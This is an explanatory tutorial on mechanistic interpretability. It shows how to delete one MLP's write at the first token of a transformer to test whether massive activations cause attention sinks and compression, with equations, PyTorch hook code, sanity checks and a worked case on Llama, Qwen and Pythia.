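# Removing one MLP's output at one token to test a mechanism in language models

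## Tokens, the residual stream and the effects under test

A transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models, keeps a running vector for each token (a piece of the input text), and each part of the network adds a vector to it. A researcher can therefore remove one contribution and see what changes. In the simplest version of this experiment, the researcher chooses one MLP (the small feed-forward network in each layer), deletes the vector it adds at one token, runs the rest of the model as usual, and checks whether an effect seen in the intact model is still there.

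Researchers have used this experiment to study the first token of a text, where an early MLP in many models adds an enormous vector. In later layers, attention concentrates on that token, and the token vectors as a group look as if they have nearly collapsed onto a single direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the enormous vector causes both effects.

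### What one layer computes

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token occupies a numbered position. In many models position 0 holds a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that comes before the text itself. Write $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$, counting both from 0. This running vector is the residual stream at that position. A layer has two sublayers, attention and then the MLP, and each adds its output to the stream:

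$$z_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + a_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad a_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_0^{(\ell)}),\dots,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

$$x_i^{(\ell+1)} = z_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad m_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

The vectors $a_i^{(\ell)}$ and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ are the two sublayers' writes at position $i$. Researchers call the design pre-norm because RMSNorm rescales the input before each sublayer without changing the running sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, after the last layer, the stream equals the token's initial vector plus every sublayer's write. Each write is thus a separable term in a sum, but later sublayers compute their own writes from the sum so far, so removing one term usually changes the terms after it.

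Attention moves information between positions. A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and each head multiplies the rescaled vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{w\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_w/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})} \quad (j \le i), \qquad \alpha_{ij}=0 \quad (j>i)$$

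Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Many models also encode position in the queries and keys, which the formula omits. The head's output at $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$, and a final matrix combines the heads' outputs into the write $a_i$. The causal mask sets $\alpha_{ij}=0$ for $j>i$, so no token can attend to later tokens.

Because of the mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so its vector depends only on the first token. An MLP processes each position separately, so removing its output at position 0 doesn't change any other position's vector at the end of that layer. Any later difference at those positions must come through the keys and values that attention heads compute at position 0.

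The MLP in Llama-style models has the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and SiLU is a smooth function close to the identity for large positive inputs. Because the formula multiplies two functions of the same input, some outputs can grow with the square of that input. This will matter for the enormous vector.

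RMSNorm divides a vector of $d$ coordinates by its root-mean-square size and then applies a learned gain $g$ to each coordinate:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = g\odot\frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_{k=1}^d h_k^2}}$$

If $h=(1000,\,1,\,-1,\,1)$ and all gains equal 1, the root-mean-square size is about 500, so the normalized output is roughly $(2,\,0.002,\,-0.002,\,0.002)$. Doubling the first coordinate of $h$ would barely change the 2 but would halve the other three outputs. A sublayer downstream of a huge write therefore receives an input of ordinary length, dominated by one coordinate, and that input stays nearly the same from layer to layer.

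### Massive activations, sinks and compression

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) gave the enormous values their name and a working definition: a residual-stream coordinate with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. The massive values in that model always fall in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, they appear only at the first token.

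They also appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B, they emerge at the output of the second layer and stay almost constant until the thirtieth of 32 layers. Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced such jumps to one or two early sublayers, in this model the second layer's MLP. When the rescaled vector lines up with one direction, that MLP acts as a quadratic amplifier for a few output coordinates. Later sublayers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates, until an MLP near the end writes roughly the opposite vector and cancels the massive output. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single coordinate of the early MLP's input controls whether the massive output appears. Because one or two writes account for nearly the whole vector, an experimenter has a specific target to delete.

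An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. Here is an invented head with a sink at position 0, on a text of four tokens. Each row shows how one token distributes its attention:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.92&0.08&0&0\\0.90&0.04&0.06&0\\0.88&0.03&0.04&0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

To measure this, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues average each column to get a score for head $h$ in layer $\ell$, then count the share of the layer's $H$ heads whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

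$$\text{sink-score}_k^{(\ell,h)}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha_{tk}^{(\ell,h)}, \qquad \text{sink-rate}_k^{(\ell)}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb 1\big[\text{sink-score}_k^{(\ell,h)}\ge\tau\big]$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, $k$ the position under study, and $\tau$ is usually 0.3. The example head scores $(1+0.92+0.90+0.88)/4=0.925$.

Four tokens are too few for this measure. The mask forces the top-left entry to be 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over every permitted token would still score about 0.52, well past the threshold of 0.3. At 64 tokens the same head would score about 0.07. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), who devised the metric in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, recommend comparing scores only at a fixed length. They chose 0.3 because it was strict and fairly insensitive to length, and they say there is no principled way to find the best value.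 With this threshold, they found a first-token sink in 99% of heads across all layers of LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL.

The same work suggests how a massive activation could produce a sink. The first token's keys are short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which is enough for the first token to receive most of their attention. Its values are short too, so a head that puts 90% of its attention on that token adds very little to the residual stream. Many researchers therefore interpret the sink as a way for a head to leave the stream almost unchanged.

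Compression is a property of all the token vectors in a layer together. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $X$ and compute its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r$, which measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix-based entropy is

$$H(X)=-\sum_{j=1}^{r}p_j\log p_j, \qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

This measure is high when the vectors spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that it falls sharply in the middle layers of models that generate text left to right, and called the dip a compression valley.

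The name can mislead, because the entropy can fall while most of the tokens stay as distinct from one another as before. Suppose four tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1. The entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. If the first vector grows to length 100 and the others don't change, the first direction's share becomes $10000/10003$ and the entropy drops to about 0.004 bits. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove more generally that if the first vector's squared length is $c$ times the combined squared lengths of all the others, the top direction's share is at least $c/(c+1)$. A large enough first vector therefore forces the entropy towards zero.

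### From co-occurrence to cause

In the intact models, the three phenomena change together. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models on 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems and recorded the length of the BOS vector, the entropy and the sink rate at every layer. Layer-to-layer changes in BOS length had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in sink rate one layer later. The second correlation varied considerably between models.

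*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places correlations like these on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causal evidence. They show that two things vary together, but it takes an intervention to show that changing one changes the other. The first token is unusual for a reason unrelated to any MLP, because every other token can attend to it while it can attend only to itself. Training might use that position for a sink and for a massive activation separately, so the two could occur together without one causing the other.

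An ablation is an intervention of the required kind. During a run of the model, the experimenter overwrites a component's output with something else (zeros, an average, or its value on another text) and lets the later computation proceed. If the effect shrinks, the component was to that extent necessary for it. Barez and colleagues turn this into a score, which for an effect of average size $E$ is

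$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{E_{\text{ablated}}}{E_{\text{intact}}}$$

If the sink rate fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the necessity would be about 0.67. The formula requires a quantity that is large when the effect is present. Entropy falls as compression sets in, so for compression one would use the size of the entropy drop.

Deleting a component's output tests whether the component is necessary for an effect, but not whether it is sufficient. In Barez and colleagues' strict sense, a component is sufficient if the effect survives when the experimenter replaces everything else. A looser test copies the component's output from a run that shows the effect into a run that does not (activation patching) and checks whether the effect returns. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use logic gates to show that a component can have one property without the other. If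 either of two MLPs can supply a vector that later layers need, each is sufficient, but deleting only one changes nothing. If later layers need both, deleting either one destroys the effect, but restoring one alone does not bring it back.

It also matters how much of the model may respond. Let $m$ be the original write, $\tilde m$ its replacement, and $Z(m)$ everything the later sublayers write when they receive $m$. For a measured quantity $Y$,

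$$\text{total effect}=Y(\tilde m,Z(\tilde m))-Y(m,Z(m))$$

$$\text{direct effect}=Y(\tilde m,Z(m))-Y(m,Z(m))$$

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) applied this distinction to transformers, with the model's output scores as $Y$. Deleting a write and letting the later layers respond gives the total effect. Suppose an experimenter deletes a write in layer 0 and measures the sink rate in layer 10. Every sublayer in between receives a different vector at the first token and might write something new there, perhaps even a replacement for the missing vector. To get the direct effect, the experimenter holds those intermediate writes at their original values, so that only the deleted vector is missing when layer 10 computes its attention.

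The main question is whether the large early MLP write at the first token causes the sink and the compression or only accompanies them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues call the overlap of massive activations and sinks largely an artefact of architecture, because changing the normalisation can suppress the massive activations and leave the sinks in place. A transformer can therefore have sinks without massive activations, but an existing model trained in the usual way may still rely on the vector for its sinks, and deleting the write tests whether it does.

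A huge first row lowers the entropy as a matter of algebra, so for compression the experiment only has to establish that this write makes the row huge and that no later layer rebuilds it. No comparable theorem links the huge row to the attention sink, so the causal claim there depends much more on what happens when the write is removed.

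## Defining and removing one MLP's contribution at one token

An ablation tests a claim only if the claim specifies a layer, a token and an outcome, and if some result would count against it. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the claim might be that the layer-0 MLP's output at the BOS token causes the attention sink there. To test this, the experimenter removes that output on a set of 64-token texts and measures the sink rate at position 0 in layers 1 to 31. The measurement excludes layer 0 because its attention runs before its MLP.

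The claim fails if the BOS vector shrinks to an ordinary length and the sink rate barely changes. If another MLP keeps the vector huge, the experimenter hasn't removed the proposed cause, so a surviving sink isn't evidence against it. It helps to set the cutoff before the run, for instance a necessity score below 0.2 in the middle layers.

A sink rate counts only heads above a threshold, so as an outcome measure it misses a fall in one head's attention to BOS from 0.9 to 0.35. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026)RELIED instead on a continuous score, the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position, over all heads in most of the model's layers. They left out the first half because early tokens have few alternatives to the first position, and they cut all 300 test texts to 40 tokens. Skipping every MLP in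 the model lowered this score from 0.563 to 0.283. This result supports a role for MLPs in general but doesn't isolate the first MLP's role. They skipped every MLP because later ones process the position signal in a similar but weaker way.

Averaging over layers can also mislead, because a large change in a few layers can look like a slight change in all of them. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the BOS token from the input to Llama 3.1 8B, and the sink rate over all layers fell from 93.7% to 89.4%. From layer 2 onwards the rate hardly changed (95.39% with BOS, 95.35% without), so nearly all of the drop was in the first two layers, as a layer-by-layer plot would have shown.

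### Finding the layer

To find the candidate MLP, one runs the intact model on a text and plots the length of each attention and MLP sublayer's output vector at the chosen token against depth. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) makes this plot for the BOS token in Llama 2 13B, where the MLP in layer 3 adds a vector far longer than any before it. In the 7B model, the corresponding MLP is in layer 1. In the 70B model, the sink vector forms in two steps, at layers 2 and 8, so removing either contribution alone would leave part of the vector in place.

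Published tables of such layers use different numbering. Cancedda counts layers from 0. Shangwen Sun and colleagues count attention and MLP sublayers separately, starting from 1, so their even-numbered block $b$ is the MLP of layer $b/2-1$ in Cancedda's numbering. Their blocks 4 and 8, for Llama 2 7B and 13B respectively, are therefore the same MLPs that Cancedda found in layers 1 and 3. An off-by-one error would remove an ordinary MLP output instead and produce a convincing null result.

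Some disagreements are harder to explain. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, place the jump at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version. Peng and colleagues find it within the first two layers. Different criteria for the jump may account for some of this gap, because Shi and colleagues observe that the first token's norm in Llama 3.1 keeps growing after the layer they name. For Qwen2.5 7B, Shi and colleagues list one layer, while Shangwen Sun and colleagues list two blocks. It is safest to make the plot for the exact model and prompt format used in the experiment.

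Length alone doesn't show whether a write builds the large vector or cancels it. In the last few layers of Llama 2 13B, the MLPs and attention heads also write long vectors at BOS, but these erase the sink vector. A signed measure separates the two cases. Take the state $x$ at a middle layer, where the sink is present, and let $w_s$ be the embedding and each write up to that point, so that $x=\sum_s w_s$. Then define

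$$\text{share}_s=\frac{w_s\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}, \qquad \sum_s \text{share}_s=1$$

A share near 1 means the write accounts for almost all of the state, and a negative share means the write opposes the state.

The plot should also include the embedding. In Google's Gemma 7B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the BOS vector is already long when it enters layer 0. The gap in length between BOS and the other tokens opens because the other vectors shrink, so deleting any one early MLP's write in that model would not remove the large vector.

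### What the deletion changes

Let $p$ be the chosen position and $\ell$ the chosen layer. The ablation drops only the last of the three terms that make up the state after that layer:

$$x_p^{(\ell+1)}=x_p^{(\ell)}+a_p^{(\ell)}+m_p^{(\ell)} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \tilde x_p^{(\ell+1)}=x_p^{(\ell)}+a_p^{(\ell)}$$

The first two terms keep their values because the model computes both before the MLP runs. Every later sublayer then computes a new write from the altered state. If $\tilde a$ and $\tilde m$ denote these new writes and the model has $L$ layers, the final state is

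$$\tilde x_p^{(L)}=x_p^{(L)}-m_p^{(\ell)}+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\Big[\big(\tilde a_p^{(k)}-a_p^{(k)}\big)+\big(\tilde m_p^{(k)}-m_p^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

A procedure that needs less compute keeps only the first two terms on the right. It subtracts the recorded write from the final state and leaves all later writes frozen. The two procedures can give very different answers, as in a toy model whose residual stream is a single number, with no normalisation. The stream starts at 2, attention adds 1 and the MLP adds 10, which gives 13. The MLP in the next layer subtracts 9 from any state above 5 and adds 1 to any other, so the intact model ends at 4. Subtracting the first MLP's write from that final state gives −6. Deleting the write and rerunning the model gives $2+1+1=4$, the same as the intact run.

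At the first token of Llama 2 7B, an early MLP writes a massive activation and a late MLP cancels it. If an experimenter subtracts the early MLP's output from the final sum, the late MLP's output remains, and the result is about as extreme as the massive activation itself. If the experimenter instead reruns the model without the early MLP's output, the late MLP receives a state without the massive activation and may write something quite different.

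Subtracting the MLP's output from the final sum can't show its effect on the attention sink, because the model has already computed every attention weight by then. To measure the direct effect on one layer's attention, the experimenter has to subtract the output from the state entering that layer. For the output scores, or logits, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines a component's direct effect as its term in the final sum, projected onto the correct next token.

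Deleting the MLP's write at one position is also a narrower intervention than removing the MLP from the model. In one test on Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues removed the whole feed-forward network in the layer where massive activations appear. This also removes its writes at the other tokens, which supply the queries that are compared with the sink's key. If the sink weakened after such a removal, the cause could be the change at the sink token or the changes at the other tokens. With a one-position deletion, the other tokens enter the next layer as they would in the intact run.

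### Where the change can spread

Because of the causal mask, the removal doesn't affect positions before $p$ in any layer. Later positions stay unchanged until layer $\ell+1$, where they attend to the new key and value at $p$.

The key determines how much attention $p$ receives, and through the softmax it also affects the attention that every other token receives. In layer $\ell+1$ this has an exact form, since all the queries at later positions and all the other keys are still the original ones:

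$$\tilde\alpha_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{1-\tilde\alpha_{ip}}{1-\alpha_{ip}} \qquad (i>p,\; j\ne p)$$

Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the sink and the ablation lowers that to 10%. The weights on all the other tokens grow by a factor of $0.9/0.1=9$. Before the ablation, the head may have written almost nothing to the stream, because the sink's value vector is short. Now it adds the other tokens' values at nine times the previous strength. From layer $\ell+2$ on, the later tokens' own states have changed, so their queries, keys and values all differ from the intact run.

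The logits at position $p$ depend on the deleted write directly, because the final state at $p$ contains it as a term, and indirectly through the later sublayers at $p$. If $p$ is the last token of the prompt, these logits give the prediction the experimenter usually cares about, and there are no later positions.

Since the first token attends only to itself, Shangwen Sun and colleagues can express the whole attention sublayer at that position as one fixed matrix applied to the normalised state. When BOS comes first, the state at position 0 in each layer is therefore the same for every prompt, as Cancedda points out. This also holds in the ablated run. An experimenter can find the large write by running the model on the BOS token alone, and deleting it removes the same vector from every text. The effect on later tokens still varies from text to text because those tokens' queries vary. Averaging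 the write over prompts returns the original vector, which rules out some standard replacements.

### How normalisation magnifies what remains

In the residual stream, the deletion removes one term and leaves the others as they were. The next sublayer, however, receives the stream after RMSNorm, and there the other terms change as well. Take a stream with $d=4$ coordinates and all gains equal to 1. The state before the MLP is $(1,-1,2,0)$ and the MLP writes $(0,0,198,0)$. The intact state and its root-mean-square size are

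$$(1,-1,200,0), \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{1+1+40000}{4}}\approx 100.0$$

so the next sublayer receives about $(0.01,-0.01,2.0,0)$. Without the write, the state is $(1,-1,2,0)$, with a root-mean-square size of $\sqrt{6/4}\approx1.22$, and the next sublayer receives about $(0.82,-0.82,1.63,0)$.

The third coordinate, the only one the MLP wrote to, has fallen by less than a fifth, while the first two have grown about 82-fold. In general, the deletion multiplies every remaining term by $S/\tilde S$ at the input to the next sublayer, where $S$ and $\tilde S$ are the root-mean-square sizes before and after the deletion.

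Normalisation also limits how large the intact value can be in a later layer's input. Shangwen Sun and colleagues prove that no coordinate of a normalised vector can exceed $\sqrt d$ before the gains apply. The example has four coordinates, so its limit is 2, which it nearly reaches. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, so its limit is 64, even when the massive activation is in the thousands in the residual stream.

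So the ablation removes the large component from the next sublayer's input and scales up all the small components that the large one had suppressed. If the sink disappears, the cause might be the loss of the large component, the return of token-specific content to the key at position 0, or both. At the last token, the same rescaling applies to the logits, and Rushing and Nanda find that it accounts for some self-repair.

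### Parallel blocks, output norms and biases

The equations so far describe a serial layer, in which the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it. Pythia, a family of models that interpretability researchers use heavily, follows the parallel design of *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022):

$$x_i^{(\ell+1)}=x_i^{(\ell)}+\mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{LN}_1(x^{(\ell)})\big)_i+\mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{LN}_2(x_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

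LN is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it rescales them. Both sublayers start from the same state, so there is no intermediate state between them. Removing the MLP's write still means dropping the last term. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also ablate Pythia 410M but give only the serial equations, which does not affect the ablation itself. Recomputing the MLP's write from the serial formula would be a mistake, because that formula includes the attention write in the MLP's input. Recording the write during the run avoids this.

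The parallel design also limits the first MLP's input. Pythia encodes position by rotating queries and keys inside attention. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) points out that in GPT-J, a related parallel model, these rotations never enter the residual stream. The layer-0 MLP in such a model therefore receives only the token's embedding. It writes the same vector for a given token at position 0 and position 50, so any MLP write specific to the first position must come from a later layer. In a serial model like Llama, the layer-0 MLP also receives the attention write, which differs at position 0.

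Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes this out for attention in Gemma 2, and *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes Gemma 3 as having such a norm after both attention and the MLP. For the MLP the write is then

$$m_i^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{RMSNorm}_{\text{post}}\Big(\mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}_{\text{pre}}(z_i^{(\ell)})\big)\Big)$$

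The output of the second norm is the vector that enters the sum, so it is the one to record and plot. For a full deletion, it makes little difference whether the raw MLP output or the norm's output is set to zero, because RMSNorm maps zero to zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The choice matters much more for subtler changes. For example, halving the raw MLP output has almost no effect, because the second norm restores its length.

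Many MLPs also end by adding a bias, a learned vector that doesn't depend on the input. *ClusterFusion++* (2026), a fast implementation of Pythia, has to include such terms in the MLP. If $W_{\text{out}}$ is the MLP's last matrix, $u_i$ the vector it multiplies and $b$ the bias, the write is

$$m_i=W_{\text{out}}u_i+b$$

Setting $m_p$ to zero removes the bias $b$ along with everything the MLP computed for this token, while setting $u_p$ to zero keeps $b$. The bias is the same at every position, so it can't by itself explain why one token is special, and keeping it gives a slightly cleaner test of the token-specific part. Either choice is defensible if the experimenter reports it. In Llama, the two methods are equivalent because the MLPs have no bias.

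A few recent designs don't use a plain sum. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) describes one from the Kimi Team in which each sublayer takes a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs, $h_\ell=\sum_r \pi_{r\to\ell}v_r$. Softmax sets the weights $\pi_{r\to\ell}$ by comparing a learned query with each normalised output. There is no running total from which to delete a term, so "deleting the write" could mean either of two different ablations. Setting the output to zero gives it a score of $\exp(0)=1$, so it still takes up some of the weight, whereas removing it from the list of candidates redistributes that weight among the others.

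### Code and checks

Most libraries let the user attach a hook to a module. A hook is a function that the library calls when the module has finished, and whatever the hook returns replaces the module's output. In the style of PyTorch, the ablation looks like this:

```python
def delete_write(mlp, pos):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        output = output.clone()      # keep the original intact
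        output[:, pos, :] = 0        # all texts, one position
        return output
    return mlp.register_forward_hook(hook)

intact = model(tokens, use_cache=False)

handle = delete_write(model.layers[0].mlp, pos=0)
try:
    ablated = model(tokens, use_cache=False)
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

The module's path varies between models, and in Gemma 2 or 3 the hook goes on the norm that follows the MLP. The last lines remove the hook even if the run crashes, because a hook left in place would ablate the next run, which is supposed to be intact, without any warning. Measuring sinks also requires the model to return its attention weights. Many of the fastest attention routines never store these, so the experimenter may have to select a slower one.

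A few checks catch most mistakes:

- In the intact run, the embedding plus all recorded writes should equal the final state before the last normalisation. Some libraries return that state only after normalising it, and then the sum won't match. A mismatch can also mean that the hooks are recording the wrong vectors, as they would on Gemma's raw MLP output.
- A hook that returns its input unchanged should leave every logit the same. So should one that overwrites the write at $p$ with its own recorded value, which also tests the indexing.
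- In the ablated run, all states up to the input of layer $\ell$ should match the intact run, and so should every position before $p$ at every depth. After layer $\ell$, only position $p$ should differ, by exactly the deleted write. Other positions may differ from the end of layer $\ell+1$.
- With BOS at position 0, the ablated states there should be the same for every text in the dataset, up to rounding.

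### Padding, BOS tokens, caches and precision

The experiment can pass all the checks on one test sentence and still go wrong on a real dataset, where texts in a batch have different lengths. Many libraries add padding tokens to the left of the shorter texts, so index 0 is a padding token in every row but the longest. The attention mask prevents real tokens from attending to padding, so removing the MLP's output at index 0 has no effect on them in those rows, and averaging over the batch understates the ablation's effect. Padding on the right fixes this, as does looking up the first real token in each row and giving the hook one position per row.

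The sink moves with the first real token. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2026) in which blocking any token from attending to earlier positions was enough to turn it into a sink. A left-padding mask blocks the first real token in the same way. The sink score must therefore be computed for that token, and its average should exclude padding rows.

In some models, there may be nothing to ablate unless the text starts with BOS. Peng and colleagues found that removing the BOS token cut the sink rate in Mistral 7B v0.3 from 87.5% to 1.9%. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that without BOS, Gemma 7B and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 had no massive activations, and Gemma 3 had smaller ones. Llama 2 is less sensitive. Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran their main experiments without BOS, and adding it did not move the massive activations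 in the 7B and 13B models. In Mixtral 8x7B, however, some massive activations moved to the BOS token.

A doubled BOS is easier to overlook. It typically occurs when a chat template already contains the token and the tokenizer adds another. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the BOS token in Llama 3 8B has massive activations wherever it appears. Removing the MLP's output at position 0 may then leave a second massive activation at position 1, which can still act as a sink for later tokens. The sink rate at position 0 could fall to zero and seem to confirm the claim, even though the sink has only moved to position 1.

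The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text, is a poor way to detect either problem. Peng and colleagues found that doubling BOS raised the loss of Llama 3.1 8B only from 2.66 to 2.68, and that removing it from Mistral's input lowered the loss from 2.44 to 2.39. Printing the first few token numbers of each prompt is quicker and more reliable.

During text generation, a hook that deletes the MLP's output at index 0 will also delete it at every generated token. The model processes the prompt once, caches the keys and values of every position, and then processes one new token at a time. On each of these later steps, the MLP's output contains only one position, whose index is 0. Applying the hook only while the model processes the prompt avoids this error. The ablation still affects the generated text because the cache holds the altered keys and values. But if the cache comes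 from an earlier intact run, the model never recomputes position 0, so the ablation has no effect.

Massive activations are large enough for rounding to matter. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 16 between 2,048 and 4,096. The largest activation that Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported in Llama 2 7B, 2,622, becomes 2,624. Later layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinate, or about 3 to 26, and rounding erases any addition below 8. The recorded writes then won't add up to the state at that coordinate, even if the code is correct. The sum check should use 32-bit numbers, whose spacing in this range is about 0.0002, and a tolerance relative to the size of the state.

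For the same reason, the hook should delete the write before the model adds it to the stream. Suppose a coordinate holds 1.3 and the MLP adds 2,624. In bfloat16 the sum rounds to 2,624, so subtracting the write afterwards leaves 0 instead of 1.3. Entropy calculations also need precision, because they square the singular values. If the first token's vector has a length of 1,000 and the others have lengths near 1, the squares differ by a factor of a million. Computing the squares from the matrix of dot products between tokens in 32-bit arithmetic can introduce errors of several percent in the small ones, which 64-bit arithmetic avoids.

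## Worked case: the first token in three models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted early MLP outputs at the BOS token in three open models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M. The deletion removed the compression in all three. It also removed the attention sink in Llama, but not in Pythia. The sink result is the stronger evidence about how the models work, because the entropy used to measure compression includes the vector that the deletion shortened.

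### The pattern before any intervention

In the intact models, the norm of the BOS vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically in layers 0 to 5. Entropy falls and the sink rate climbs at about the same depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that each model has the jump at the same layer whatever the text, which is layer 5 in Pythia 410M. All three changes appear around step 1,000 of that model's 143,000 training steps and continue to occur together for the rest of training. Models of 70 to 120 billion parameters show the same pattern, though the evidence for them comes from a single mathematics problem.

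The correlations given earlier, −0.9 with entropy and 0.58 with the sink rate, are between layer-to-layer changes. They are averages over models, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.25 respectively.

Both correlations are less informative than they look. A 32-layer model has only about 31 such changes, and most of them are small, so the one or two layers where the vector appears or disappears largely determine each coefficient. The entropy is also calculated partly from the BOS norm, so the two would move together even if nothing else in the model responded to the large vector. The sink rate has no such overlap, so its weaker correlation is more informative about the model.

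The timing also fits the causal claim, since Shi and colleagues find that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the jump. But the large vector can't fully explain a sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured sinks on 20,000 educational web texts and compared the texts with the strongest and weakest sinks. The sink scores differed mostly in the middle and last layers. Since the BOS vector is the same for every text, the difference must come from the other tokens. In GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the sink rate rises and falls from one layer to the next. They suggest this is because every other layer restricts attention to a local window, from which many tokens can't reach BOS.

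### Removing the write

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues zeroed the MLP's output at the first token in the layers where the massive activation emerges. In Qwen2 and Pythia, this activation builds up in more than one stage. Removing the MLP output at one stage reduced the compression, and removing it at all of them eliminated the compression.

| Model | MLP writes deleted at BOS | Compression | Sink at BOS |
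|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | layer 0 | gone: entropy 0.4–0.5 instead of 0.02 | gone: sink rate 0 instead of 0.85–1.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | layers 3 and 4 | gone | similar to Llama |
| Pythia 410M | layers 5 to 7 | gone | still present |

In Llama, the BOS norm never exceeded twice that of the other tokens. This confirms that the deletion worked and that none of the 31 later layers rebuilt the vector.

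The paper's text puts the norm of the intact BOS vector at about 100 times that of other tokens, while the caption of the corresponding figure mentions a spike of 1,000 times. Both could be correct if the caption compares the BOS vector's norm with its own earlier value.

The units of the entropy matter more. The text gives the Llama values in bits, but the paper's six-model plot labels the same measure "normalized entropy", which would normally mean a fraction of the maximum. If the ablated model's entropy were 0.5 bits, a single direction would still hold at least 89% of the total squared length, and it would be odd to call the representations decompressed. If 0.5 is instead a fraction of the maximum, which is $\log_2 101\approx6.66$ bits for a text of 101 tokens, the entropy is about 3.3 bits and the recovery is substantial. The second reading is more plausible, and the theorem below gives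 it some support.

### Why one long row forces the entropy down

The bound $c/(c+1)$ given earlier is a special case of a theorem about any matrix $X$ whose rows are token vectors $x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}$. Let $M=\lVert x_0\rVert^2$ be the squared length of the first row and $R=\sum_{i\ne0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ the combined squared length of all the others. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The alignment of the other rows with the first is

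$$\kappa=\frac1R\sum_{i\neq0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

which is 0 if they are all perpendicular to it and 1 if they all lie along it. The theorem states that the largest singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2\;\ge\;M+\kappa R.$$

For a unit vector $v$, $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ is the sum of the rows' squared projections onto $v$, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value this sum can take. When $v$ points along $x_0$, the first row contributes its full squared length $M$, and each other row contributes $\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$. These contributions add up to $M+\kappa R$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M+\kappa R$.

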